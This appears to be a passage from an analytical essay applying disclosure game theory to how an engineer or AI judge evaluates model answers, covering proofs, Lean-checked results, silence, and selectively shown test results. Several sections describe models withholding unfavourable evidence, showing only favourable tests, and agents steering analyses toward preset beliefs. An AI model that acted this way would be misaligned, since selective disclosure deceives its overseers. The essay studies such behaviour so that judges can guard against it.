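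The condition also holds in the game where the model prefers somewhat more reliance than the judge does. With a bias of 0.12, a model whose answer has a 0.5 chance of being correct does better if the judge believes the chance is between 0.5 and 0.74, but never if the judge believes it is lower than 0.5. Every arrow therefore points upward, so there are no loops. If the model can prove the probability, full disclosure is an equilibrium, whereas cheap talk could convey only whether the probability was above or below 0.26. Full disclosure also reduces the model's average loss from 0.0496 to 0.0144, because evidence lets the judge believe the model when it tells the truth. The same holds when the bias is 0.25 or more and cheap talk conveys nothing.

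Suppose a hostile model gains most when the engineer does as badly as possible, like the misaligned AI in Fudenberg and Liang's work. It then benefits if she believes that a correct answer is wrong or that a wrong answer is correct. These incentives form a loop, so neither state is a worst case that she can assume when the model is silent. The model will therefore withhold its proofs of correct answers, even if proofs are free and perfect. An engineer who accepts only proved answers gets 0 from this model, so the rule protects her from harm but brings her no benefit.

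### Guarantees in place of proofs

Some answers cannot be proved in advance, but later events show whether they were right. A car buyer cannot judge the quality of an engine but can easily tell when the car breaks down. Grossman showed that a warranty can then take the place of proof. A seller who knows its product is good loses little by promising to compensate the buyer for a breakdown. Buyers who see anything less than full cover conclude that the seller is hiding poor quality, so in equilibrium even a monopolist offers full cover.

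An AI developer could offer the engineer something similar. Suppose the developer charges 1 when she accepts an answer and pays her 5 if it turns out to be wrong. She breaks even in both cases: a correct answer gives her 1 − 1, and a wrong one gives her −4 − 1 + 5. If the answer is correct with probability r, the developer earns on average

1 − 5(1 − r) = 5r − 4.

This is positive only if r is above 0.8, the engineer's threshold for accepting an answer. A developer who knows r will therefore offer the deal only on answers the engineer should accept. If the price were slightly lower, the engineer would share in the gain.

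This works only if someone can later show that the answer was wrong. The developer makes the payment, so it changes the model's behaviour only if the developer trains the model to avoid such losses or withholds the model's doubtful answers.

### What greater capability adds

With cheap talk, a more capable model can make things worse for the judge, because it can more easily hide the flaws in a wrong answer. Greater capability mostly helps the judge when the evidence can be checked. Many claims have a certificate, which is evidence that lets someone confirm the claim without repeating the search behind it. For example, the engineer might never find a file that the program damages, because there are too many possible files to try. A capable model can read the code, locate the fault and construct a file that triggers it, and the engineer only has to run the program on that file.

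Suppose the model can find proofs for a share c of its correct answers. A judge who accepts only proved answers gets 0.7c on average. The judge therefore gets 0.07 from a weak model that finds proofs for a tenth of its correct answers, and 0.63 from a stronger one that finds them for nine tenths. The judge needs no extra skill to benefit from the stronger model. The model's extra skill also doesn't get more wrong answers accepted, because even the most capable model can't prove a wrong answer.

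The opposite answer, that the program never damages a file, would need a mathematical proof, which may be as hard for the engineer to follow as the code itself. A proof assistant such as Lean can do most of the checking. The author of a proof writes every step in a formal language, and Lean automatically checks that each step follows from earlier ones by accepted logical rules.

### A machine-checked proof

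In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic produced machine-checked proofs that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether some setting of a group of on-off switches meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying every setting of n switches takes 2ⁿ attempts. According to the hypothesis, any algorithm's running time must grow exponentially with n, though possibly more slowly than 2ⁿ. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume the hypothesis or a stronger version of it.

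Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI both found faster algorithms on 16 October, Anthropic's with no human input. Both companies published proofs in Lean. OpenAI's first written account of its result was unreadable, and a team spent ten days rewriting it. A judge could have learned little from that first account, but Lean accepts or rejects a formal proof whether or not anyone can follow the argument.

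Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem written in the file, but not that this theorem is the one the reader has in mind. Novaknown compares it to a calculator, which gets the arithmetic right even if the user typed in the wrong equation. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, notes that Lean's own guidance makes the same distinction. A reader also has to check the axioms and imported files, because a proof establishes its theorem only if its assumptions are acceptable.

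The difference mattered for OpenAI's result. Its paper and its Lean file give different upper limits on the algorithm's running time:

| | Running time |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's paper | 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n) |
| OpenAI's Lean proof | 2 to the power O(n (log log n)² / √log n) |

Both exponents grow more slowly than n, so either result refutes the hypothesis. But Lean did not verify the paper's faster running time, as a reader might have assumed on hearing that it had verified the paper. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, which Stefan Szeider of TU Wien published the day after the announcement, found that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker limit.

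Anthropic's Lean proof covers the main theorem of its paper. The company acknowledges that no machine checks whether the formal statement matches the paper, and it kept the statement's file short so that a reader can compare the two. AI models did the comparison at Anthropic, and other instances of the models that wrote the proof reviewed it. This adds little for a judge who doubts the model, because a model's assurance that two texts mean the same thing is cheap talk, even when it accompanies a machine-checked proof.

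Further formal work can reduce how much people have to check by reading. Both companies' Lean proofs measured time on a theoretical machine, while their papers referred to something closer to an ordinary computer. In November, Carlos Toledo, an independent replicator who works with Claude, reported machine-checked results that closed most of this gap, though some connecting steps remained in ordinary prose. Toledo also notes that whether the formal definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one is still a matter of interpretation and has not been proved.

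Even a correctly stated theorem can mislead someone who expects too much of it. Szeider calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that achieves the paper's running time tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. The theorem is a major advance in theory, but a company hoping for faster scheduling software would gain nothing from it.

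The engineer faces the same problem on a smaller scale. A model with a wrong answer cannot prove that her program damages files, but it might prove that an older version does, or that the program fails on a kind of computer her company doesn't own. Suppose that for one wrong answer in ten, the model produces such a proof and she fails to notice the mismatch. If she still receives valid proofs for all the correct answers, her average payoff is

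0.7 − 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.58,

compared with 0.70 if she always noticed. Here greater capability can work against her, because a better model may be better at finding true theorems that resemble the one she wants. She can guard against this by writing the formal statement herself, before the model begins its search, and accepting a proof of that statement only.

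## When missing evidence tells the judge little

An engineer who writes the formal statement herself and accepts only a proof of it will never accept a wrong answer. But often she will get no proof and have to decide what that means. By the unraveling argument, she should assume the worst, which is a mistake when models with good answers also give no proof.

### Correct answers that have no proof

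Suppose that when an answer is correct, the model finds a checkable proof with probability q and shows it. A wrong answer never has one. The engineer is certain to see no proof if the answer is wrong, and sees none with probability 1 − q if it is correct, so silence multiplies her odds by 1 − q. With a prior of 0.7 and q = 0.6, her posterior after silence is

0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3) = 0.28/0.58 = 0.48.

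She rejects, as she would have on the prior alone. Out of every 100 answers, she accepts 42 correct ones, for an average payoff of 0.42 per answer, and rejects 28 other correct ones. If every correct answer had a proof, her average payoff would be 0.7.

The table repeats the calculation for higher priors, with q still at 0.6.

| Prior | Posterior after silence | Best response to silence | Value with these proofs | Value with no proofs | Value if every correct answer had a proof |
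|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.48 | Reject | 0.42 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | Reject | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | Accept | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

At a prior of 0.95, the engineer accepts the answer with or without a proof, so disclosing one doesn't change her decision and the model has no reason to look for one. She would reject an answer given without a proof only if q were above about 0.79.

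How the judge should interpret silence therefore depends on q, which varies widely between questions. It is high when a capable model answers that the program damages files, but may be very low when the model answers that the program never does. If q is 0.05, silence lowers a prior of 0.7 only to 0.69.

The value of q also rises as models improve. Suppose the engineer learned from an older model that q is 0.6, and her prior that an answer is correct is 0.95. If she still uses that q for a newer model that finds proofs for 90% of its correct answers, she will accept its unproved answers, although her posterior after seeing no proof should be 0.66. She gets 0.75 per answer this way, but would get 0.855 by insisting on proof.

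### Hiding among models with nothing to show

In these examples, a proof can only help the model, so it has no reason to withhold one. But a model whose evidence shows that its answer is mediocre may have reason to withhold that evidence and appear to have none.

Dye (1985) studied this problem in firms in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Managers often withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In Dye's model, a manager who knows nothing cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can pretend to know nothing.

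The same thing happens in the earlier example where the judge chooses how much to rely on an answer whose quality is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. Suppose the model can prove the quality of its answer only 60% of the time. If it never disclosed, silence would be worth 0.5, so a model that can prove a quality of 0.6 or 0.8 does so. The remaining silence comes from two groups. Models without proof make up 40% of all cases and have an average quality of 0.5. Models that could have proved a quality of 0.2 or 0.4 make up another 30% and have an average of 0.3. Silence is therefore worth

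(0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3) / 0.7 = 0.41.

This is slightly more than 0.4, so a model that could prove a quality of 0.4 stays silent, and unraveling stops.

The judge's mean squared error is 0.030, but it would be 0.020 if the model always showed any proof it had. Withholding proof also makes the judge rely less on good answers that can't be proved. The judge relies on an unproved answer of quality 0.8 at a level of 0.41, which would be 0.5 if the model didn't withhold proof of weaker answers. Weak answers are harder to hide when proofs are more common. If the model could prove quality 90% of the time, the judge would rely on an unproved answer at a level of 0.29, and the model would withhold proof only when its answer had a quality of 0.2.

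Greater suspicion of silence does not solve the problem. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives a short proof that this kind of game has only one equilibrium value for silence. As in Milgrom's proof, the judge's average reliance must equal the average quality, 0.5. If a second equilibrium gave silence a higher value, the judge would rely more on silent models and no less on any other, so average reliance would exceed 0.5. A judge who reads silence as 0.2 can get weak models to disclose, but only by underrating every good answer that has no proof.

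### Evidence that costs something to show

A model may also withhold evidence because disclosing it is expensive or risky. The developer may not want to pay for the computation that a formal proof takes, and attackers may learn how to break a program from a file that breaks it. Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) introduced disclosure costs of this kind.

Let s be the judge's reliance after silence and c the cost of disclosure, measured in the same units. The model discloses if the quality of its answer minus c is at least s. As Bertomeu and colleagues write it, the equilibrium condition is

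s = the average quality of answers whose quality is below s + c.

Suppose every model can prove its quality, but doing so lowers its payoff by 0.15. In one equilibrium, models with a quality of 0.6 or 0.8 disclose and the others stay silent, so s = 0.3. A model with a quality of 0.4 stays silent because disclosing would leave it with 0.25, which is less than 0.3.

But there is another equilibrium in which only a model with a quality of 0.2 stays silent. Silence is then worth 0.2, so a model with a quality of 0.4 discloses, because it gets 0.25 after the cost. The judge learns the model's quality in every case. Bertomeu and colleagues prove that full disclosure can be an equilibrium whenever the cost never exceeds what the sender's information is worth, and they criticise the common claim that disclosure costs imply withholding.

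They also give a reason to expect the less informative equilibrium. Suppose the judge currently reads silence as 0.2, and the model says, "I am silent because proof is burdensome, so read my silence as 0.3." Models with a quality of 0.2 or 0.4 both gain if the judge agrees. A model with a quality of 0.6 does not, because it keeps 0.45 by disclosing. The new reading is accurate if the models that gain from it are the ones that stay silent, so the judge has grounds to accept it. In general, this test selects the equilibrium with the least disclosure.

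The effort of disclosure may also vary from case to case and be the model's private information. Dye's setting is the special case in which disclosure takes either no effort or infinite effort. For a judge who accepts or rejects, the reason for a missing proof may not matter. If acceptance is worth 1 to the model, and the effort of finding a proof is above 1 for 40% of correct answers and below 1 for the rest, the engineer's posterior after silence is again 0.48.

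When disclosure costs vary, silence is harder to interpret because the judge cannot infer a single quality below which models disclose nothing. Some evidence from firms suggests that these costs do vary. If the cost were fixed, managers would publish only sufficiently good forecasts, but the forecasts that Bertomeu and colleagues examined included a substantial amount of bad news. Their estimates suggest that disclosure costs are high on average and vary widely.

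### Evidence that is hard to read

Reading evidence can also take effort. Suppose every answer comes with a document that the model presents as a proof, and 60% of correct answers have a real proof. If the effort of checking a document lowers the engineer's payoff by k, checking every document gives her 0.42 − k per answer. When k is above 0.42, she does better to reject every answer without reading its document, so the real proofs are no more useful to her than assurances.

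A judge may also misjudge the strength of the evidence. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) adds such errors to Dye's model and finds that firms disclose more as the noise increases, because the weakest firm that discloses gains from being confused with stronger ones. In the example with four qualities, suppose the judge can see that a model has shown evidence but cannot tell how good it is. If models with proof of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 all disclose, the judge relies on each as if its quality were 0.6. A model with a quality of 0.4 would stay silent if the judge read evidence more carefully, but here it prefers to disclose, so the judge sees more evidence while learning less from it.

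### When the judge can only say yes or no

Unraveling can stop even when the model always has evidence and showing and reading it take no effort. Suppose again that the model knows the probability θ that its answer is correct, that every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and that the engineer can only accept or reject. Knowing θ exactly would be worth 0.1 to her and would lead her to accept one answer in five. The model can now prove any true statement about θ, perhaps from its record on similar questions.

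The model can do better by proving only that θ is "at least 0.6". This is true of every answer with θ between 0.6 and 1, and the average θ of these answers is 0.8. That just meets the engineer's threshold, so she can accept them all. The model then gets two answers in five accepted. The engineer's gains on answers above 0.8 cancel her losses on those below, leaving her with a net gain of 0.

For this to unravel, a model with a θ of 0.95 would have to distinguish itself from one with 0.65. It gains nothing by doing so, because the engineer already accepts its answer. If she were choosing what share of the company's records to move, proof that θ is 0.95 would persuade her to move more, so the model would provide it.

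"At least 0.6" is only one of the statements that could become the standard.

| Statement the model proves | Answers accepted | Average θ of those answers | Value to the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.60 | 40% | 0.80 | 0 |
| At least 0.65 | 35% | 0.825 | 0.044 |
| At least 0.70 | 30% | 0.85 | 0.075 |
| At least 0.75 | 25% | 0.875 | 0.094 |
| At least 0.80 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.100 |

Each row is an equilibrium if the engineer is sceptical of statements weaker than the standard. For example, when the standard is 0.70, she treats "at least 0.65" as exactly 0.65. The last row is worth as much to her as knowing θ exactly. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, and *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) confirms this for a more general game.

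The engineer can try to move the model to a higher standard by refusing the lower one. She loses nothing on average by refusing "at least 0.6", because accepting it gained her nothing on average. Refusing "at least 0.7" is harder, because she loses 0.075 per answer until the model starts to prove more.

Adding a third option does not necessarily restore full disclosure. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, consider a buyer who can buy nothing, a product, or the product with an add-on. Quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer wants the product if its expected quality is at least 1/2, and also wants the add-on if that expected quality is at least 3/4. The seller earns 0.5 if the buyer takes only the product and 1 if the buyer takes both.

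In the seller's best equilibrium, the seller sends the same message and sells the bundle whenever quality is above 11/16 or between 1/4 and 5/16. The high-quality products average 0.84, more than the bundle requires, so the seller can mix in some poor ones without losing the sale. Products of middling quality sell without the add-on. A buyer may therefore pay for the full bundle when the product's quality is 0.3, but does not when it is 0.6.

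The same market has a fully revealing equilibrium, and other equilibria that give the seller every payoff in between. Shishkin and colleagues point out that voluntary disclosure can therefore leave the receiver much worse off than a rule requiring disclosure. For AI answers, such a rule might require the model to give its exact success rate on similar questions instead of a minimum it chooses.

### Committing to a rule in advance

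A sender could also commit to a disclosure rule before learning anything. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, and the standard example comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011). A prosecutor wants convictions, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the court convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor commits to an investigation that recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Half of the defendants recommended for conviction are guilty, so the court follows the recommendation and convicts 60% of all defendants.

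Titova and Zhang explain why the prosecutor needs to commit to a rule. A prosecutor who could choose the message after learning that a defendant was innocent would always send the one that leads to conviction, not just 3/7 of the time, and the court would stop trusting it. If the prosecutor can prove guilt but cannot commit, the court convicts only the guilty.

A model that knows for certain whether its answer is correct is in the same position as the prosecutor. It needs commitment to reach the 87.5% acceptance rate calculated earlier. If it can't commit but has a proof for every correct answer, its acceptance rate is 70%.

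A model that knows only a probability may not need commitment. When every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, no rule could get more than 40% of answers accepted, because any larger group would average below 0.8. The model reaches that limit by proving "at least 0.6" whenever it can. It cannot send this message for worse answers, since a model with a θ of 0.5 cannot prove the statement. The prosecutor needed a binding promise because he had to treat identical innocent defendants differently, whereas here the answers differ in θ and the requirement to tell the truth separates those that reach 0.6 from those that don't.

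Titova and Zhang prove that this holds whenever the receiver has two options and the state varies continuously. With a finite number of states, the sender comes close to the same payoff if each state is improbable enough. Verifiable evidence is then as good, or nearly as good, for the sender as the power to commit, and in the engineer's case that leaves her with nothing. Ali and colleagues similarly conclude that if the sender never gains by proving the state exactly, almost any pair of payoffs that a binding rule could produce is close to the payoffs in some equilibrium of the disclosure game.

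Several equilibria exist, and the most informative one sometimes depends on the judge reading silence in an odd way, as Gieczewski and Titova (2026) show in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*. In their example, an incumbent politician learns whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit the times, and can reveal this or say nothing. Voters get a payoff of 1 from the suitable challenger, 0 from the unsuitable one and 0.9 from the incumbent. Unsure voters re-elect the incumbent, so the incumbent wants to stay silent in both cases.

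Voters can still make the incumbent reveal the truth by treating silence as strong evidence for, say, the left-wing challenger. But that belief is unjustified, because the incumbent has the same reason to stay silent either way. Gieczewski and Titova reject equilibria in which some group of sender types could announce a different plan that would benefit them all and that only they would want to join. Here, only the equilibrium with complete silence passes their test. An AI model that gains when the engineer postpones a decision would likewise have the same reason to stay silent, whichever decision was right.

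### Judges who think too well of silence

All of these results assume that the judge draws the correct inference from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people do. In its laboratory game, an informed sender chose whether to disclose information to a receiver, who then acted. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld.

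The senders seem to have understood this. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Withholding bad news can benefit a sender who faces receivers like these, so the senders were not simply failing to follow the unraveling argument.

Suppose that in the example with four qualities, every model can prove its quality for free. Credulous judges read silence as average quality, 0.5, while the others correctly infer which models stay silent. The model doesn't know which kind of judge it faces. If fewer than half of the judges are credulous, a model with a quality of 0.4 gains by disclosing, and only a model with the lowest quality stays silent. If more than two thirds are credulous, the model with a quality of 0.4 always prefers silence. Between one half and two thirds, either outcome is possible.

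When 70% of judges are credulous, for example, those judges rely at 0.5 on silent answers whose average quality is 0.3. The other judges correctly read silence as 0.3, but they can no longer tell an answer of quality 0.2 from one of quality 0.4, as they could if every judge were sceptical.

Accepting unproved answers does more harm as models get better at finding proofs. At a prior of 0.9, an engineer who accepts them instead of insisting on proof loses 0.04 per answer if the model can prove 60% of its correct answers, and 0.31 if it can prove 90%.

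Feedback helped the people in Jin and colleagues' experiment, but it is hard to get for AI answers. An engineer who rejects an unproved answer may never learn whether it was correct, and one who accepts a wrong answer may not discover the mistake for months.

### AI judges that overlook gaps

A judge can hold missing evidence against a model only after noticing that it is missing, and language models have been poor at noticing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave them an original document and a copy with text removed, and tested whether they could identify the missing text. They did far worse at this than at finding added text, and had more trouble when less was missing. Putting markers where text had been removed helped substantially, which supports the explanation that a model's attention mechanism has nothing to attend to where text is absent.

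*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in AI judges of clinical notes. Medical practices use AI scribes to write up consultations, and a second model can compare the note with the transcript. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with one sound note and one that either lacked a fact from the transcript or contained an added or altered one. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the sound one, where guessing would give 0.50.

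Across eight judge designs, the figure ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Asking explicitly whether the note was complete made the judges flag more notes, including more sound ones. Repeated votes and automated prompt rewriting did not solve the problem. The judges ran without extended reasoning, to match the budgets of real deployments, so these figures may understate what current models can do. Judges from a second model family showed the same gap between omissions and other errors, though one of them caught about a fifth of the omissions with few false alarms.

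People may catch omissions and false statements at more similar rates. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the errors, whether omissions or false statements. That study used a different task, so the comparison is only rough.

The AI judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. A series of separate calls based on these steps caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the sound ones. A single prompt with the same steps caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both methods still missed most omissions, especially when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

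These tests don't measure how AI judges respond to strategic silence. The scribes had no incentive to hide anything, and the judges only had to notice a gap, not explain it. The engineer's task is harder in one respect, because she has no transcript listing what the model could have shown her.

Before asking about the compression program, she could write such a list herself, as a form with a line for each kind of evidence a correct answer might have, including a damaged file, the version of the program that damaged it and the steps that reproduce the fault. An empty line would then work like the markers in *AbsenceBench*. She would still have to judge how often a correct answer leaves that line empty.

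The form can include only the kinds of evidence she knows about. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) gives the example of a restaurant owner who has a quality rating and a customer who may not know that ratings exist. If the customer knows about ratings, every owner except perhaps the one with the lowest rating will display theirs. If the customer does not, they infer nothing from a missing rating, and owners with below-average ratings keep theirs hidden. Similarly, an engineer who does not know that a machine can check a proof about her program will not find it suspicious when an answer comes without one.

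## Evidence that is true but selected

A damaged file settles the engineer's question because no such file exists if the program is sound. Most evidence is weaker, because it sometimes turns up even when the answer it supports is wrong. A model can then mislead the engineer using only true statements that she can check, because she doesn't see what it left out.

### One pass out of ten

Suppose the engineer now knows that the program damages some files, and the model claims to have found the fault responsible. She must decide whether to pay for the repair the model recommends, with the same payoffs as before and the same prior of 0.7. The diagnosis predicts what the program will do to any file, so each file is a test. A correct diagnosis passes each test with probability 0.9, since other faults sometimes interfere, and a wrong one passes with probability 0.3. Test results are independent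 conditional on whether the diagnosis is correct.

If the engineer picks a file herself and the diagnosis passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so her posterior rises to 0.875 and she accepts.

Now suppose the model runs ten tests and shows her one pass. She can repeat that test and get the same result. But the model has a pass to show whenever at least one of the ten succeeded. For a correct diagnosis this is practically certain. For a wrong one the probability is

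1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.972.

The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.972, or about 1.03, and her posterior is 0.706. She should reject.

| Tests the model chooses from | Chance a wrong diagnosis has a pass to show | Likelihood ratio of the pass | Posterior | Value to the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 0.875 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 1.94 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 1.52 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 0.74 | 0 |
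| 10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.71 | 0 |

With these payoffs, letting the AI choose which of three tests to show is enough to make a pass worthless. An engineer who mistakes the best of ten tests for a random one accepts the diagnosis and loses 0.47 per answer on average, almost as much as by accepting every diagnosis unread.

Several passes are weaker evidence when the model chooses which tests to show. Three passes on tests the judge had picked herself would raise her posterior to 0.98. If the model picked the three from ten tests, a wrong diagnosis would pass enough of them 62% of the time, and her posterior would be 0.79, just short of the threshold.

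### What restores the information

The engineer can choose the tests, but she should wait until the model has committed to a diagnosis, because otherwise the model could fit the diagnosis to the tests. If she picks three files and accepts the diagnosis only if it passes on all three, she gets 0.48 per answer.

The judge can also require the model to show every result. Each pass multiplies her odds that the diagnosis is correct by 3, and each failure divides them by 7, so she accepts when at least seven of the ten tests pass. A correct diagnosis passes at least seven tests 98.7% of the time, and a wrong one does so 1.1% of the time. Her average payoff is 0.68, close to the ceiling of 0.70. The same ten tests added nothing to her payoff when the model showed her only one result.

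Knowing how many tests the model ran can help the judge just as much, provided the model is free to show as many passes as it likes. If she knows it ran ten, she can assume that any test it leaves out failed, and she again gets 0.68 by refusing anything less than seven passes. She has to insist on seven, because if she accepts any set of passes that brings her posterior to 0.8, the model can settle on showing four, and she then gets only 0.28. If the model can show only one pass, knowing that it came from ten tests only gives her a reason to ignore it.

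When the judge doesn't know how many tests a model ran, models that did not select their evidence suffer too. If the model is equally likely to have run one test or ten, a single reported pass gives the judge a posterior of 0.78, so she rejects the diagnosis even when the model ran only one test. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) finds a similar loss for a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can privately run more. If the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many more, and the sender could gain by showing a selection, the sender can't do as well as it would with a fully binding commitment. This gives the sender its own reason to want a record of its attempts that it cannot edit.

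Some records have no expected length, so readers can't tell from the length whether part is missing. Jiang gives the example of a hedge fund that trades privately for a while before it opens to investors. Its manager can start the published record after the early losses, and investors can't rule out that the true record is longer. A long record still has some value, because a manager with a short history can't produce one. If two starting dates make the fund look equally good, the manager in Jiang's equilibrium never chooses the later one.

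### A capable model has more to select from

A wrong diagnosis passes three tests in ten, so collecting ten passes takes about 33 tests on average. An analyst with time for only twelve tests would get ten passes about once in 5,000 attempts, while a model that can run a hundred would practically always get them. But if nobody had selected the tests, ten passes would multiply the engineer's odds that the diagnosis is right by 59,049.

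The same thing happens in statistics, where a dataset usually allows many reasonable analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had AI agents study four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. The researchers told every agent to be rigorous but gave different agents opposing beliefs about the answer.

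Agents tended to report results that matched their belief about whether immigration raises or lowers support for welfare. The two groups' results were almost identical in the first round but diverged as the agents decided what to try next. The gap widened further when they chose which model to report. A smaller gap appeared even after the researchers scrambled the data to remove any relation between immigration and welfare attitudes.

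The reports gave little sign of this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of them, and at least two of three human experts approved 31 of the 40 they read. The reviewers could judge whether the reported analysis was sound, but they did not see the other 99 analyses. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often such a search finds an effect that isn't there. They gave four frontier agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. An analysis fixed in advance would give a statistically significant result about 5% of the time. The agents reported one between 54% and 98% of the time, depending on the model.

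AI agents also make selection easier to detect, because they can log their work and a judge can rerun them. Miao and colleagues used the agents' logs to collect 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that had passed review, and 71% of them gave a negative estimate. A reader can compare a reported result with these analyses to see whether it is typical or extreme. The comparison depends on which agents ran the analyses, and Gunsilius and colleagues object that adding agents with more extreme beliefs would make an extreme result look normal.

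One method reruns the agent on random portions of the data and compares how often it picks the same analysis when that analysis looks favourable with how often it picks it overall. The ratio estimates how much the agent's choice depended on the result, which is what a judge most needs to know. Multiplying the reported p-value by this ratio corrects for the selection. In one test, GPT-6-Luna tried to restrain its own search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant as it did overall, so a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.07. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings back to near 5%. The method assumes that the agent accurately reports which analysis it ran and would choose that analysis reasonably often on new data.

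A model that has more results to select from does not always take advantage of them. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes two agents told to pick the defensible analysis whose result best fitted a hypothesis. The share of estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, and both increases were within the margin of error. The first agent mainly changed the verdict it wrote about its estimates.

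Models also show little bias in which facts they include when they have only a few to summarise. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 model configurations three favourable and three adverse facts about a decision, and compared their neutral summaries with ones written for an institution that had a goal, such as more enrolments. Even in the most affected model, the shift towards favourable facts amounted to about one fact in every ten summaries. The models more often moved the good news to the front or softened the bad, as when a possible bill of $8,900 becomes "just $8,900". Checking each fact would not reveal either change. The summaries in these experiments had room for all six facts, whereas the engineer reads one page about a hundred tests.

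*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) recommends that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis also publish the range of results from alternative analyses and the exact prompts. For the engineer, the equivalent would be a full test log and the instructions the model followed when it ran the tests.

### How people read selected evidence

A judge could in principle protect herself by discounting the evidence she is shown. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, *Review of Economic Studies*, 2026) tested how well people do this in an experiment that builds on Milgrom's model and involved 414 students in New York.

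An urn was red or yellow with equal probability. The sender saw its colour and a number of balls drawn from it, each marked A, B, C or D. A balls made up 45% of a red urn and 10% of a yellow one. The sender could show the receiver some of the balls but could not fake any. The sender's pay rose with the receiver's confidence that the urn was red, while receivers earned more for accurate guesses. Everyone knew how many balls the sender had drawn, and everyone saw the full results after each of the 30 rounds.

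When the sender had drawn only one ball and showed an A, receivers put the probability that the urn was red at 0.82 on average, exactly what one random A ball justifies. When the sender had drawn 50 balls and could show one, receivers who saw an A put the probability at 0.64 on average, so they understood that the sender had chosen the ball. But a yellow urn yields at least one A in 50 draws 99.5% of the time, so if every sender showed the best ball, an A would justify only about 0.50. Some senders were more candid than that, but even allowing for this, receivers' guesses in this condition averaged 10 percentage points too high.

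The researchers measured how much receivers learned by the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess.

| Balls the sender may show | Balls drawn | Predicted correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

A larger pool can help receivers. When the sender can show three balls, theory predicts that receivers learn more if the sender draws ten than if the sender draws only three. Three draws from a red urn are all As only 9% of the time, so even a sender with good news often has only a mixed set to show. With ten draws, a red urn yields at least three As 90% of the time and a yellow urn 7%, so three As are good evidence of a red urn, and a sender with a red urn can usually show them. With 50 draws, a yellow urn also yields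 at least three As 89% of the time, so showing three is very weak evidence of a red urn.

Senders who had more balls than they could show almost never stayed silent, so the reasons for silence hardly matter here. Requiring them to show three balls would change almost nothing, because they already do. Farina and colleagues suggest naming in advance which items the sender must show, or letting the sender show more. Raising the limit from one ball to three helped a great deal when the sender had drawn ten balls, but made no significant difference when the sender had drawn 50.

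A minority of senders chose not to mislead. When the urn was yellow, they often showed their worst balls, although this lowered their earnings. In the condition with 50 draws and three balls to show, they made up 17% of senders and averaged 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who always showed their best. This is one reason senders' messages carried more information than theory predicts. A model trained to get its answers accepted would lose reward by behaving this way.

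Selected true evidence can also mislead AI judges, as Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found.

### An AI told to use only true claims

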